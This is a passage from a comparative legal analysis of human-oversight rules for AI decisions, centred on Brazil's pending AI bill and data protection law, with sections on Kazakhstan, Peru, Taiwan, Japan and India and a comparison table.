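Brazil has no AI statute. The Senate passed the main proposal, Bill 2338/2023, in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by late August 2026 and apparently still hadn't at the start of December. The binding rules are in a data protection law, which lets people ask for a review of an automated decision, and a resolution on how courts may use AI.

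Brazil's AI bill would do more for people affected by AI decisions than the AI laws of Vietnam and Korea do. It would require companies to supervise their systems and give affected people the right to have a person review those decisions. But both provisions depend on whether the system is high-risk, and the Senate's list of high-risk uses does not mention credit scoring.

### How the human reviewer disappeared

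Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law of 2018, known by its Portuguese initials LGPD, covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and affect a person's interests. It expressly includes decisions that define someone's credit profile, so it covers automatic loan refusals. The requirement that a decision affect a person's interests is a lower threshold than the GDPR's, which requires a legal or similarly significant effect.

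An applicant refused by a bank may ask for a review. She may also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The bank can withhold trade secrets, but if it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

The law that Congress passed in July 2018 required the reviewer to be a *pessoa natural* (natural person), meaning a human being rather than a company. President Michel Temer deleted those words in December through a provisional measure, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress confirms it. Congress confirmed the measure in 2019 but tried to restore the requirement in a softer form. A new paragraph would have required a natural person to carry out the review, under rules from the data protection authority that took account of an organisation's size and the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro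 vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. He said it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would affect credit analysis and the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

The LGPD therefore gives a right to review without specifying who or what must carry it out. A bank can review a refused application by running it through the same model again. Doing so with corrected data will fix a refusal caused by a missing digit in the applicant's income, but it will produce the same refusal if the model undervalues everyone from her postcode. One could argue that "review" implies a human reviewer, but that is hard to defend when two presidents have removed wording that would have explicitly required one.

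A 2011 law on credit records lets consumers ask a lender to review a decision made exclusively by automated means, but it does not require the reviewer to be human.

### From the Senate to the Chamber

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the first version of the bill in May 2023, using a draft by a commission of jurists (Senado Federal, *PL 2338/2023*, 2023). A temporary committee then spent more than a year revising it. The rapporteur, the senator who writes the committee's report and revised text, explained the last major round of changes in late November 2024 (Gomes, *Complementação de Voto*).

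The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 after a deal between government and opposition. According to Brasil de Fato, the dispute was about passages on disinformation and the "integrity of information", and the rapporteur withdrew some passages to get the bill through on a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of individual votes. The full Senate approved it the same way on 10 December. Congresso em Foco names three senators who spoke against it: Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão. The bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's official record.

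The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set 25 November 2025 as the deadline for his report, with a committee vote before the end of the year. The committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025, according to the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025), but the report took much longer than planned. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still working on the text and progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). On 25 August, during an election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur.

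Motta has a practical reason to want the Senate's agreement first, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes. The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill that came from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a special committee does not, so the new Chamber might have to start again with another rapporteur.

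A narrower bill, also still a draft, could become law before this one. In June 2026 the Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation approved a proposal on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

### The two versions compared

The 2024 column below follows the rapporteur's November text. The changes senators made afterwards mostly concerned other subjects.

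| Point | Bill as introduced, 2023 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Human participation and effective human supervision | Effective and adequate human supervision and determination, according to risk |
| Who may contest a decision | Anyone it affects legally or significantly | People affected by a high-risk system |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Human review | Yes, unless provably impossible | Yes, for decisions by high-risk systems, depending on context, risk and available technology |
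| What supervisors must be able to do | Five abilities, including override and stopping the system | Understand, interpret, decide and intervene |
| When a company may omit supervision | No exception | If it is provably impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not listed |
| Autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | Banned |

The most important change is that the 2024 text gives the rights to contest a decision and to ask for human intervention or review only to people affected by a high-risk system. Under the 2023 text, a person had these rights whatever the system's risk level, as long as the decision had legal effects or significantly affected her interests. Gomes presents the change as a gain in legal certainty, and it is one for companies, which can check a list before they launch a product. Customers are worse off, because a customer knows how badly a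 refusal has affected her but has no say in how a company or regulator classified the software.

Gomes also removed a separate right to "human determination", reasoning that the rights to explanation, contestation and review already cover it for high-risk systems. These rights only partly overlap with it, because determination means that a person makes the decision, whereas the others apply after the decision is made. The 2023 bill required significant human involvement and a final human determination when a decision was hard to reverse or could endanger life. In the 2024 text, determination appears only as part of a general principle.

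Article 6 of the 2024 text lets a person contest a system's decisions, recommendations and predictions and request a review of them, but the right to *human* review covers only decisions. If a loan officer refuses an application after reading a model's score, the bank could argue that the model made a prediction and the officer made the decision. The applicant could still contest the score, which is more than the LGPD offers her when a person was really involved, but the bank could have a program handle her complaint.

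The right to human review also depends on the "state of the art", which the bill defines as reasonable and available technical means. This condition makes sense for explanations, because some models are difficult to explain, but it is odd for human review, because a reviewer needs little more than a readable file and permission to change the result.

### What supervisors must be able to do, and who may waive it

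The 2023 bill closely followed Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It required supervisors of a high-risk system to be able to do the same five things, including staying aware of automation bias, overriding an output and stopping the system.

Article 8 of the 2024 text reduces this to four verbs, "compreender, interpretar, decidir e intervir" (understand, interpret, decide and intervene), and leaves their meaning to regulation. "Decide" presumably includes the power to override an output, and "intervene" could well include stopping the system, but a company could dispute both readings until a regulator settles them. The article no longer mentions automation bias, and neither version mentions the supervisor's time.

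The later text does add one useful duty in Article 18, which requires a deployer to document the degree of human supervision that contributed to a high-risk system's results. In the Vietnamese example, a credit officer approved 400 files a day and no rule required anyone to keep a record of how she did it. A Brazilian inspector could ask for such a record, at least if documenting the "degree" of supervision requires more than a line in a manual saying that a person checks the results.

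The bill is less clear about who must build supervision into the system. Article 8 does not name anyone. Article 18 requires developers to supply information that helps people interpret the results, but it does not expressly require them to provide an override or a stop function, whereas Vietnam's design duty arguably does. A bank that bought a model without these functions would have to add them itself or ask the developer to cooperate.

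Companies also do not have to provide supervision if it is "comprovadamente impossível" (provably impossible) or would involve disproportionate effort, but they must then take effective alternative measures. The text does not name an authority that must agree that an exception applies. The word "provably" applies only to impossibility, so a company might not have to prove that the effort would be disproportionate. A recruitment platform that ranks two million applications could argue that supervision would take disproportionate effort because of the scale, but that scale also makes supervision important, since one flaw would affect an enormous number of people.

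The 2023 bill had a stricter exception, which applied to review instead of supervision. A company could refuse human review only if review was provably impossible, not if it merely required disproportionate effort. Even then, the company had to reconsider the decision in light of the person's arguments and repair any damage.

Article 18 also lets sector authorities decide when companies may simplify or skip its governance measures. These include the record of human supervision, so a lenient authority could remove the main evidence of whether supervision took place.

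The Portuguese text calls developers, distributors and deployers *agentes de inteligência artificial*, or "AI agents", which can confuse readers who use that term for software. The "agent" that has to take alternative measures is an organisation.

### A supervisor does not lower the risk

Vietnam takes many systems off its high-risk list when a person approves their output. In Brazil, Senator Mecias de Jesus's Amendment 130 would similarly have removed systems used in the administration of justice from the high-risk list if they had human supervision.

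Gomes rejected it because human supervision "does not necessarily guarantee" a lower level of risk. Operators may trust the results too much and fail to question them, a tendency called automation bias, which Article 8 no longer mentioned. This can lead to wrong or unfair decisions if the data is biased or nobody has adapted the algorithm to its setting. The reasoning is sound, and it is the best answer in any of these countries' documents to the idea that a system is safe if a person approves its decisions.

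The bill's own exclusion is narrower. Under Article 14, a use is not high-risk if the AI is an intermediary technology that does not influence or determine the result, or if it performs a restricted processing task. A program that sorts benefit claims by date would be excluded, but a score that an official reads before refusing a claim would not, because it influences the official even if she makes the decision.

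Some entries on the high-risk list are narrower. In education, a system that helps select students is high-risk only if it is a "determining factor". A university could therefore argue that its admissions software only informs a committee, and whether the software was high-risk would depend on how carefully the committee assessed applicants itself.

A company may also never learn which risk category its system falls into, because Article 12 treats the preliminary risk assessment as good practice rather than a requirement. The Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, universities and civil society, criticised this in a technical note of March 2026. It argued that a voluntary assessment contradicts the bill's design, since the whole bill depends on a system's risk category. The committee would make a simple assessment compulsory, with an easier version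 for small companies and low-impact systems.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The 2024 text bans developing, deploying and using autonomous weapons. It defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets "sem intervenção humana adicional" (without additional human intervention). Vilela reports that the version the Senate approved included the ban.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a weapon that can fire without human approval would still be banned if its manufacturer added a button for approving each shot. This test is stricter than Vietnam's test for civilian systems, where an approval step is often enough.

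But Article 1 excludes systems developed and used exclusively for national defence, which describes most of the weapons people worry about. The ban therefore wouldn't stop the Brazilian army from buying an autonomous weapon. It is still worth having for police weapons such as armed drones, and it would also cover private security systems and perhaps products sold to both soldiers and civilians.

### A refused loan

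Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman in São Paulo an online loan. Under present law, she can use Article 20 of the LGPD because nobody at the bank took part in the decision. When she asks for the criteria, the bank tells her that it considered her income, payment history and address. When she asks for a review, the bank runs the model again and gets the same result. The bank has arguably complied with Article 20 by responding in this way. If it withholds details as trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination but does not have to, and an audit would not by itself get her the loan.

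CGI.br points out that the bill's list of high-risk uses, as passed by the Senate, omits credit scoring. She could argue that a loan is an "essential" private service, which the list does include, but few people would consider a motorcycle loan as essential as water or electricity. Regulators could add credit scoring later, after an impact analysis and public participation. Unless they do, the bill gives her only the rights that apply to every AI system. She has a right to know that she is dealing with AI, and she keeps her existing protection against discrimination and misuse of her data. To challenge the decision, she would still have to rely on Article 20, under which the review can be a second run of the model.

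The 2023 bill gave people refused credit more protection than the later version. It listed credit scoring as high-risk, and its right to human review would have covered a serious refusal even if credit scoring had not been listed.

CGI.br wants the statute to list credit scoring as high-risk. It says credit bureaus such as Serasa score practically the whole population, and that lenders, insurers and even some employers use the scores. One Serasa product, Mosaic, sorted people into groups with names like "undisciplined consumers" and "excluded from the system". Such generalisations may help a lender identify bad risks, but a person who doesn't fit her group needs a way to show it. Unless credit scoring is classified as high-risk, the bill gives her no right to an explanation or to human review.

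If Congress accepted this amendment, the bank would have to explain the refusal free of charge, in plain language and within a reasonable time. She could contest the refusal, and a person would have to review it. The bill does not require the reviewer to have particular training or to look at new evidence, so an employee could confirm the refusal after a glance. The proposed wording also covers only scores with a "determining" role in the analysis, so a bank could argue that the model's score was one factor among several.

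Brazil's AI bill lists systems that assess eligibility for public assistance and social security as high-risk, and Article 22 adds duties for public bodies. They would have to give people an easy and effective way to get a human explanation and a human review, which the competent official would have to carry out. They would also have to record who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. Someone refused a disability benefit by the social security institute can already appeal, and people decide those appeals. The bill would let claimants ask for a human explanation or review earlier and would create a record for them to rely on.

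### Judges and their drafting tools

Courts already have binding rules. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts other than the Supreme Federal Court, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025 to replace rules from 2020. The resolution requires human supervision and bars courts from using systems whose results people cannot review or change. Judges may use generative AI for support, but not to make decisions autonomously. They must check its output and remain fully responsible for the decision.

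The resolution has its own risk categories. Systems that reach conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case are high-risk. Tools that help draft a judicial document are low-risk, provided the judge supervises the work and produces the final version. The Council therefore treats a judge's supervision as a reason to place a system in a lower category, which Gomes declined to do in the bill.

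This is easier to defend in a courtroom than in a bank, because a judge has legal training, signs the decision, and has to give reasons that a higher court can examine. But Brazilian courts have a notoriously large volume of cases, and a judge with a good drafting tool and a long backlog has a strong reason to change as little of the draft as possible. If Congress passes the bill, the two sets of rules may also conflict. The bill treats tools that help judges investigate facts and apply the law as high-risk when they endanger individual liberties and the democratic rule of law, and a judge's supervision would not change that classification.

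For protection, litigants rely on the ordinary right to appeal, which predates AI and guarantees review by other judges. They may not know that AI was used in their case. If a judge used generative AI to help write a decision, the court's internal system must record this automatically. The judge chooses whether to mention it in the decision, so an auditor can find out more easily than the losing litigant.

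### Whether a law can specify good supervision

Almost everyone in the Brazilian debate supports effective human supervision, but they disagree about what "effective" means. Bravo (2026), a thesis at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, calls the bill a robust advance but finds significant gaps in how supervision would work in practice. It also concludes that the quality of a person's intervention is hard to quantify, a finding that moved the research from measurement towards the ethics of human judgement.

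Part of industry is content with the general wording. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, praises the bill for raising the need for effective human supervision and for letting human will prevail over automated decisions. But Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta resisted the bill before the Senate vote. Companies can also endorse effective supervision fairly easily while no regulator has defined it. They would probably be less receptive to a specific rule, such as one giving each reviewer ten minutes per file.

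Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, preferred to leave detail to regulators. He rejected an amendment on public-sector AI, arguing that very prescriptive provisions would conflict with a text he had based on principles so that the law would not become obsolete. This is a good argument against writing the design of a control panel into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring conditions such as authority and time, which human reviewers will need however the software is designed.

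CGI.br has come closest to drafting a standard, though only for police use of remote biometric identification such as face recognition. The Senate text already requires the responsible official to review the algorithm's inference. The committee would also require that the affected person be able to contest the result, that the reviewer give reasons specific to the case, and that the intervention be documented so that others can audit it. Each of these requirements would give an outsider something to judge a review by, though none measures its quality.

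The same note shows a limit of human review. To find a missing person or a fugitive, police cameras must scan everyone who walks past before there is any match for an official to check. CGI.br cites a count of 495 active face recognition projects in Brazilian public security in December 2025, potentially covering some 87 million people. CGI.br would remove the bill's current exceptions to the ban on live identification and allow new ones only under specific legislation. Those exceptions would require better human review, but such review would not be a reason to grant them.

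Consumer and labour groups have focused on other safeguards. Idec (2024), a consumer institute commenting on an earlier draft, wanted every company in the AI supply chain to be jointly liable for harm without proof of fault, and argued that this would keep systems under effective control and supervision. Liability removes the need to define good supervision in advance, because a company that supervises badly pays for the resulting harm. It works better for a surgical robot than for a loan model, because a refused applicant would have to show that she suffered a loss and that the system caused it.

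The engineers' union SEESP notes that the bill seeks to strengthen human review of automated decisions about pay, but considers it still too undeveloped to fully guarantee labour rights. One amendment would have required companies to ensure human review of algorithmic decisions that affect workers' rights. Gomes accepted it in part, but he describes the resulting change as one about training and professional development.

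Of these proposals, the committee's requirement for specific reasons and an auditable record seems the easiest to extend to loans and benefits. A reviewer with 72 seconds per file can still paste the same paragraph into each one, but an auditor who found 400 identical paragraphs would know that the reviewer had not written specific reasons for each case.

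## Other national laws: Kazakhstan, Taiwan, Japan, Peru and India

The laws in Vietnam and South Korea and Brazil's bill all impose heavier duties for uses classed as high-risk, and Peru's law does much the same. Kazakhstan's law also has risk categories, but it separately classifies AI systems by whether a person can still correct their decisions. Taiwan has put human oversight into a statute that binds only the government, while Japan and India have left it to guidance.

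### Kazakhstan: three grades of autonomy

Kazakhstan's president signed the country's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). The state's legal portal carries an unofficial English translation, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Article 17(2) divides systems into three grades:

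- **Low autonomy:** the system processes data and produces recommendations, forecasts or options, but a person always makes the final choice and acts on it.
- **Medium autonomy:** the system makes decisions itself, and a person can still correct or cancel them.
- **High autonomy:** the system makes decisions itself, and correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

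A bank's scoring model has low autonomy if a loan officer makes every decision, and medium autonomy if the model can refuse applicants by itself but an officer can reverse a refusal. It would reach the highest grade only if nobody at the bank could reverse a refusal, which seems very unlikely for a loan.

The law does not ban highly autonomous systems. Article 17(3) prohibits systems with any of seven functions, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, but high autonomy is not one of them. Article 17(2) leaves "the specifics of the creation and operation" of highly autonomous systems to other laws. The more natural reading is that these systems are lawful unless another law restricts them, because the drafters did not include them in the list of prohibitions that immediately follows. One could also read Article 17(2) as forbidding anyone to run such a system until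 another law provides for it.

Few systems would reach the top grade. A company can keep a system in the medium grade by retaining a way to cancel its decisions, even if staff never use it. The law also doesn't specify how soon a person must be able to act. If a refund counts as cancelling a payment, software that sends irrevocable transfers has only medium autonomy. The words "completely excluded" might also cover a system with a working override that company policy forbids staff to use. The law lists technical impossibility separately, so exclusion presumably covers obstacles that are not technical.

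No duty depends on a system's grade of autonomy, so the difference between low and medium autonomy has no consequences in the law itself. The documents an owner must keep depend on the system's impact on security, rights and public order. Owners must classify their systems by risk, but the law doesn't assign anyone to grade them by autonomy. The law adds the quality and legality of the training data and the presence of prohibited functions to the points an audit covers, but not the autonomy grade.

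The risk categories do little to fill this gap, because they depend on what would happen if the system failed or stopped. A system is high-risk if its "disruption or termination" could cause an emergency or seriously harm the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. That suits software that runs a power grid. But a credit model that runs smoothly while unfairly refusing thousands of people would probably count as medium-risk at most, since switching it off would mainly slow the bank down. The test measures how much people depend on a system, which is useful to know before shutting it down but is a poor guide to whether its decisions need supervision.

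Article 8 imposes a broader duty on owners, possessors and users, who must ensure "continuous control" over an AI system throughout its life, to the extent that their role allows. Like Vietnam's Article 4(2), it covers systems at every level of risk, but unlike Vietnam's principle, it names the people who owe the duty. It is also narrower in one respect, because Kazakhstan requires control over the system, while Vietnam requires control over every decision and act. The owner of a highly autonomous system could therefore comply by being able to shut it down, even if nobody could cancel an individual decision. If owners identify a risk that the system will do something Article 17(3) prohibits, Article 18 requires them to act immediately, suspending or ending its operation if necessary.

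The law is less clear about the rights of people affected by a decision. A "user" may ask for an explanation of results that affect her rights, ask what data a decision relied on, and refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law obliges her to. But the law defines a user as a person who uses the system for a specific function or task, which describes a loan officer using a model better than it describes the loan applicant. Article 7 mentions users "in relation to whom decisions are made", so the drafters probably meant to include applicants too. Even if applicants count as users, the explanation is given "in the manner prescribed by the user agreement" and legislation, and the owner sets the terms of use. An applicant who refuses to deal with the model has no right under this law to have a person consider her application instead. The law leaves decisions based solely on automated processing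 of personal data to data protection legislation.

### Peru: a supervision duty in an implementing regulation

In 2023, Peru's Congress passed Law 31814, a short statute that promotes AI. The government approved its implementing regulation, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The regulation is binding, but its duties phase in by sector over several years, so a company may be covered well before it has to comply.

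Peru's regulation includes human supervision (*supervisión humana*) among its principles and requires it for high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, health care, access to social programmes and credit assessment. A Peruvian bank with an automatic scoring model therefore cannot argue that credit scoring is missing from the list, as a Brazilian bank could under the Brazilian Senate's bill.

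The duty falls on the organisation, however, and a well-supervised model can still wrongly refuse an applicant. She would seek a remedy under Peru's 2011 data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based only on automated profiling. The law makes an exception for negotiating or performing a contract, which would cover most loan applications. Under this exception, she may still put her point of view to the bank but cannot insist that a person make the decision.

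### Taiwan: a principle addressed to the government

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI law on 23 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. The law took effect when the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. The ministry calls it both the Fundamental Act and the Basic Act on its English pages.

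Article 4 of Taiwan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* (2026) sets out seven principles. The second, human autonomy (人類自主), calls for supporting people's autonomy, respecting their fundamental rights and cultural values, and "允許人類監督" (allowing human oversight). "Allowing" is weak wording, because a hospital system would satisfy it if doctors were able to oversee the system, even if none did. The article doesn't mention stopping a system, overriding its output or reviewing its decisions.

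Under the opening words of Article 4, the principle applies only to the government (政府) when it promotes the development and use of AI. A bank in Taipei that built a model nobody could oversee would therefore not breach the article. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, a regulatory tracker published by the law firm White & Case, conclude that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector.

The principle could still affect companies through the ministries that regulate them. Article 18 gives the government two years from the Act's start, until January 2028, to bring its laws and administrative measures into line with it. Until then, the ministry responsible for each sector must interpret and apply existing rules in accordance with the Act where those rules have a gap. Under Article 11, officials should favour new technology and services when rules conflict, but only if doing so is consistent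 with the Article 4 principles. A financial regulator, for example, could not properly rely on that preference to approve a system that left no room for human oversight.

Article 19 requires government bodies that use AI themselves to assess the risks and adopt rules of use or internal controls. It doesn't require an official to make the final decision, whereas Vietnam's law does, at least formally.

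On 7 July 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued the first version of its AI risk classification framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), which gives ministries a common method for writing their rules. Under the framework, regulators list the AI uses in their sector, identify the risks, assess them and respond. The framework does not directly bind AI uses outside government (Tseng and Cheng, *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, 2026).

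Two of the framework's 20 types of risk are about people giving up control. One is over-reliance, where users accept AI advice on medical, legal or financial matters without checking it. The other is loss of human autonomy, where people delegate important decisions to AI or a system makes decisions that weaken human control. The framework's example of serious harm from loss of autonomy is a system that steers people's votes, medical choices or major financial decisions without their informed consent. "Autonomy" here means a citizen's freedom to make up her own mind, which differs from an officer's power to override a model.

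The framework's entry on lack of transparency matters more for the loan applicant. Its example of serious harm to property is a credit rating that leads to a refusal with no means of appeal or explanation. If the financial regulator adopted that reasoning, it would have to treat such a scoring system as high-risk. Article 17 of the Act would then require the government to settle who is liable and to establish a remedy, compensation or insurance. The remedy need not include human review of her application.

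The framework makes it difficult for a bank to avoid the high-risk label by having an officer approve each refusal, which would often work in Vietnam. Regulators must assess the risk inherent in a use without counting existing laws, administrative measures or technical safeguards, which they consider only when they choose a response. The text doesn't mention approval by staff, but an approval step is also a safeguard, so it should count at the later stage. This order makes more sense than Vietnam's because a regulator can first decide that a use is dangerous and then judge whether the officer's check works.

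Human oversight is oddly missing from the responses that the framework suggests, which include explanatory documents, labels, prior approval, outside audits, event logs, appeal channels and, as a last resort, prohibition. Regulators may add it, since the list is only a set of options. Under the framework, they also weigh the drawbacks of not adopting AI, so a ministry that finds oversight slow or expensive could cite this as a reason to leave it out.

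In May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai said that the cabinet would set up the national AI strategy committee that the Act requires and draft the first national blueprint, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). The practical effect of the autonomy principle will depend mainly on the rules that the sector ministries adopt by 2028.

### Japan: a statute that leaves control to guidance

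The Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act, contains no duty to supervise, stop or override an AI system. Its basic principles acknowledge that misuse can harm people's rights and call for transparency and "other necessary measures". According to a newsletter by One Asia Lawyers (2026), the Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025, only Article 7 really addresses companies, and there are no penalties.

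Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures. Article 13 directs the government to issue guidelines consistent with international norms, and the system provides for human control through these guidelines. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give guidance and advice.

Japan's government adopted its main AI guideline on 19 December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), available in a provisional English translation, lists ten elements that everyone involved with AI should consider. Under the first, human-centricity, the scope and conditions of AI use "should be subject to a final decision made by a human".

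This sentence concerns the decision to use AI, and leaves open who makes the decisions that follow. If a bank's managers decide that a model may refuse loans below one million yen, people have set the scope and conditions, but no employee has to see any of the refusals. The closest power in other countries' texts is human approval, but here managers give it once for the whole system instead of case by case. This is arguably the most important form of control, because a clerk who reads a model's output can't easily repair a bad decision to deploy it. But it provides no way to notice that a sensible decision has turned out badly.

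Other parts of the guideline partly make up for this. Businesses should monitor and evaluate risks throughout a system's life, with management involved, and should work to prevent malfunctions. But the section for businesses doesn't mention a person who can override an output. The section for citizens comes closer, saying they should "make decisions under human judgment and responsibility" when they use AI. So the guideline sets a higher standard for a student who uses a chatbot than for the bank, at least for individual outputs.

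None of this is compulsory. The guideline is meant to encourage voluntary efforts and sets no single standard of appropriateness. Under it, organisations should respond according to their size, position and risks. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures such as the guideline, but it is a weak basis for treating the guideline as a duty, because the guideline leaves the choice to them. Still, One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to conclude that they need do nothing, since the guideline and the ministries' more detailed guidelines for business set the standard of conduct in practice.

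### Why Japan chose guidance

In a February 2025 report, the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council and a study group under it made the case for guidelines over rules with penalties. The draft, which Japan's Cabinet Office had published in English translation, made the same case. According to the report, penalties make rules easier to enforce but can hold back the field they regulate, and a rule that affects people's rights takes time to draft because its scope must be clear. Guidelines can change quickly as the technology does, but their main weakness, according to the report, is that they may depend on companies' goodwill.

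The report also argues that Japanese companies are so conscious of compliance that a new regulation might make them "hesitate unnecessarily" to develop and launch services. Because the field moves fast, this could damage Japan's competitiveness for years. The report therefore recommends legal restrictions only where voluntary efforts cannot be expected to work, and using existing laws wherever they already cover the problem.

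The argument about compliance supports guidance less clearly than the report assumes. If Japanese companies follow rules anxiously, they may follow official guidance anxiously too, and a vague sentence about human decisions gives them more to worry about than a precise duty would. The argument is stronger against broad statutes than narrow ones. For example, a rule requiring every automated loan refusal to include a phone number for a human reviewer would be unlikely to stop a bank from building a model.

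In a KPMG survey of 17 countries that the report cites, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

The government report bases its case for existing law on a table that matches risks with statutes. For biased hiring and dismissal, the table lists labour and anti-discrimination laws, among others. For a person who loses a public service through an AI error, it lists the constitution's guarantee of due process and the law on administrative procedure. Most of these laws help after someone has suffered harm, and they would apply whether a person or a program made the mistake. The table lists at least one law for every risk except the loss of human control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can.

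This position may change. According to One Asia Lawyers, the cabinet promised an active and continual review of the system, including the Act, in its second basic plan on AI of 14 July 2026.

### India: existing law first

India has not passed an AI statute. In November 2025, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which create no legal duties. They set out seven principles, called *sutras*. The second, "People First", calls for human-centred design, human oversight and human empowerment.

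The third principle, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The guidelines also conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can address many of the risks. The government can amend these laws where they leave gaps.

This reasoning works well for harms that are already illegal. Prosecutors don't need an AI law to charge someone who clones a voice to commit fraud. It works less well for human control, because existing law may not require any. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no counterpart to the GDPR's Article 22 and gives a refused loan applicant no right to have a person review an automated decision. She could complain that the bank used inaccurate data about her, but that would not help if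 the data was correct and the model was poor.

### Limits on autonomy, bare principles and voluntary guidance

Kazakhstan adds a possible limit on autonomy itself. Engineers can test whether a person can cancel a system's decision, and the test works in any field, so it could identify a dangerous system that no ministry had thought to list. This will matter only when another law attaches consequences to the top grade of autonomy.

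Taiwan's law states oversight only as a principle, which a company can't violate, but it gives ministries a legal basis and a deadline for writing rules that bind companies. This kind of provision may be the easiest to pass when legislators can't agree on what oversight means, but they won't know what it requires until the ministries finish the rules.

Voluntary guidance, as in Japan and India, should have an advantage over both, because officials can describe good supervision in detail without exposing anyone to a fine for getting a detail wrong. South Korea's ministry did so in checklists and model forms. The Japanese headquarters and the Indian ministry gave very little detail in their statements of principle, which are as general as a statute but not legally binding.

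## Do the definitions converge?

Lawmakers in these countries use much the same vocabulary for human control and took a good deal of the structure around it from the EU. But a comparison of the texts on seven questions shows that what these terms require still differs from country to country.

The table covers the four countries with the most detailed texts, plus Kazakhstan. It omits Taiwan, Japan and India because most of their cells would be empty, and Peru because it puts its supervision duty on organisations, much as Korea does. The Chinese and Brazilian columns contain no binding law.

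| Question | Vietnam (AI law) | South Korea (AI Basic Act) | China (Opinions on agents) | Brazil (Senate text) | Kazakhstan (AI law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control? | People in general (Art. 4); providers and deployers supply the means (Art. 14) | AI business operator (Art. 34) | User (item 6) | An unnamed supervisor (Art. 8); affected person may ask for review (Art. 6) | Owners, possessors and users (Art. 8) |
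| Over what? | Every decision and act | The system | The agent's decisions and actions | The system; the decision | The system |
| When? | During use | During use | Before some decisions; during or after others | During use; after the decision | Throughout the system's life |
| Which powers? | Control, supervise, intervene | Manage, supervise | Decide, authorise, have the final say | Understand, interpret, decide, intervene; contest, obtain human review | Control; suspend or end operation in some cases |
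| What competence? | None stated | None stated | None stated | Ability to understand and interpret | None stated |
| Who may waive it? | State agencies may reduce duties after a trial (Art. 21) | Nobody, though equivalent measures under some other laws count | User, for decisions that need authorisation | The company, if supervision is impossible or disproportionate | Nobody, though the duty depends on a person's role |
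| What triggers it? | Any AI for the principle; high risk for the detailed duties | High impact | Use of an agent | High risk | Any AI system |

### From the object of control to its waiver

Vietnam's principle is the most demanding as written because it requires human control over each decision and act. Korea and Kazakhstan require control of the system as a whole. A bank that could switch off its scoring model but not reverse an individual refusal might comply with Kazakhstan's law, but it would conflict with Article 4(2) of Vietnam's.

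Most of these powers apply while a system is running. The Vietnamese Prime Minister's decision on high-risk systems calls for "human supervision, control, and intervention capability during the operation of the system". Of the texts in the table, only China's Opinions reserve some decisions for a person beforehand, and only Brazil's bill adds a review afterwards.

Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, none of the three AI statutes in force expressly gives a supervisor the power to override an output. The words "intervene" in Vietnam's law and "manage" in Korea's may be broad enough to include that power, but a company could argue otherwise.

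Almost none of these laws set competence requirements for human overseers. The countries that borrowed from the EU's AI Act did not adopt its Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Korea mentions training only in its guidance, and Vietnam names professions only to determine which systems are high-risk.

Under Vietnam's AI law, an agency could apparently waive a company's duty to make human intervention possible. Article 21 provides for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product. Officials can suspend a trial that becomes dangerous, and they may use its results as grounds to reduce a company's duties or exempt it from them. The article doesn't exclude the human intervention duty from these exemptions. Brazil's bill largely lets the company decide whether to set that duty aside.

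### How much came from the EU

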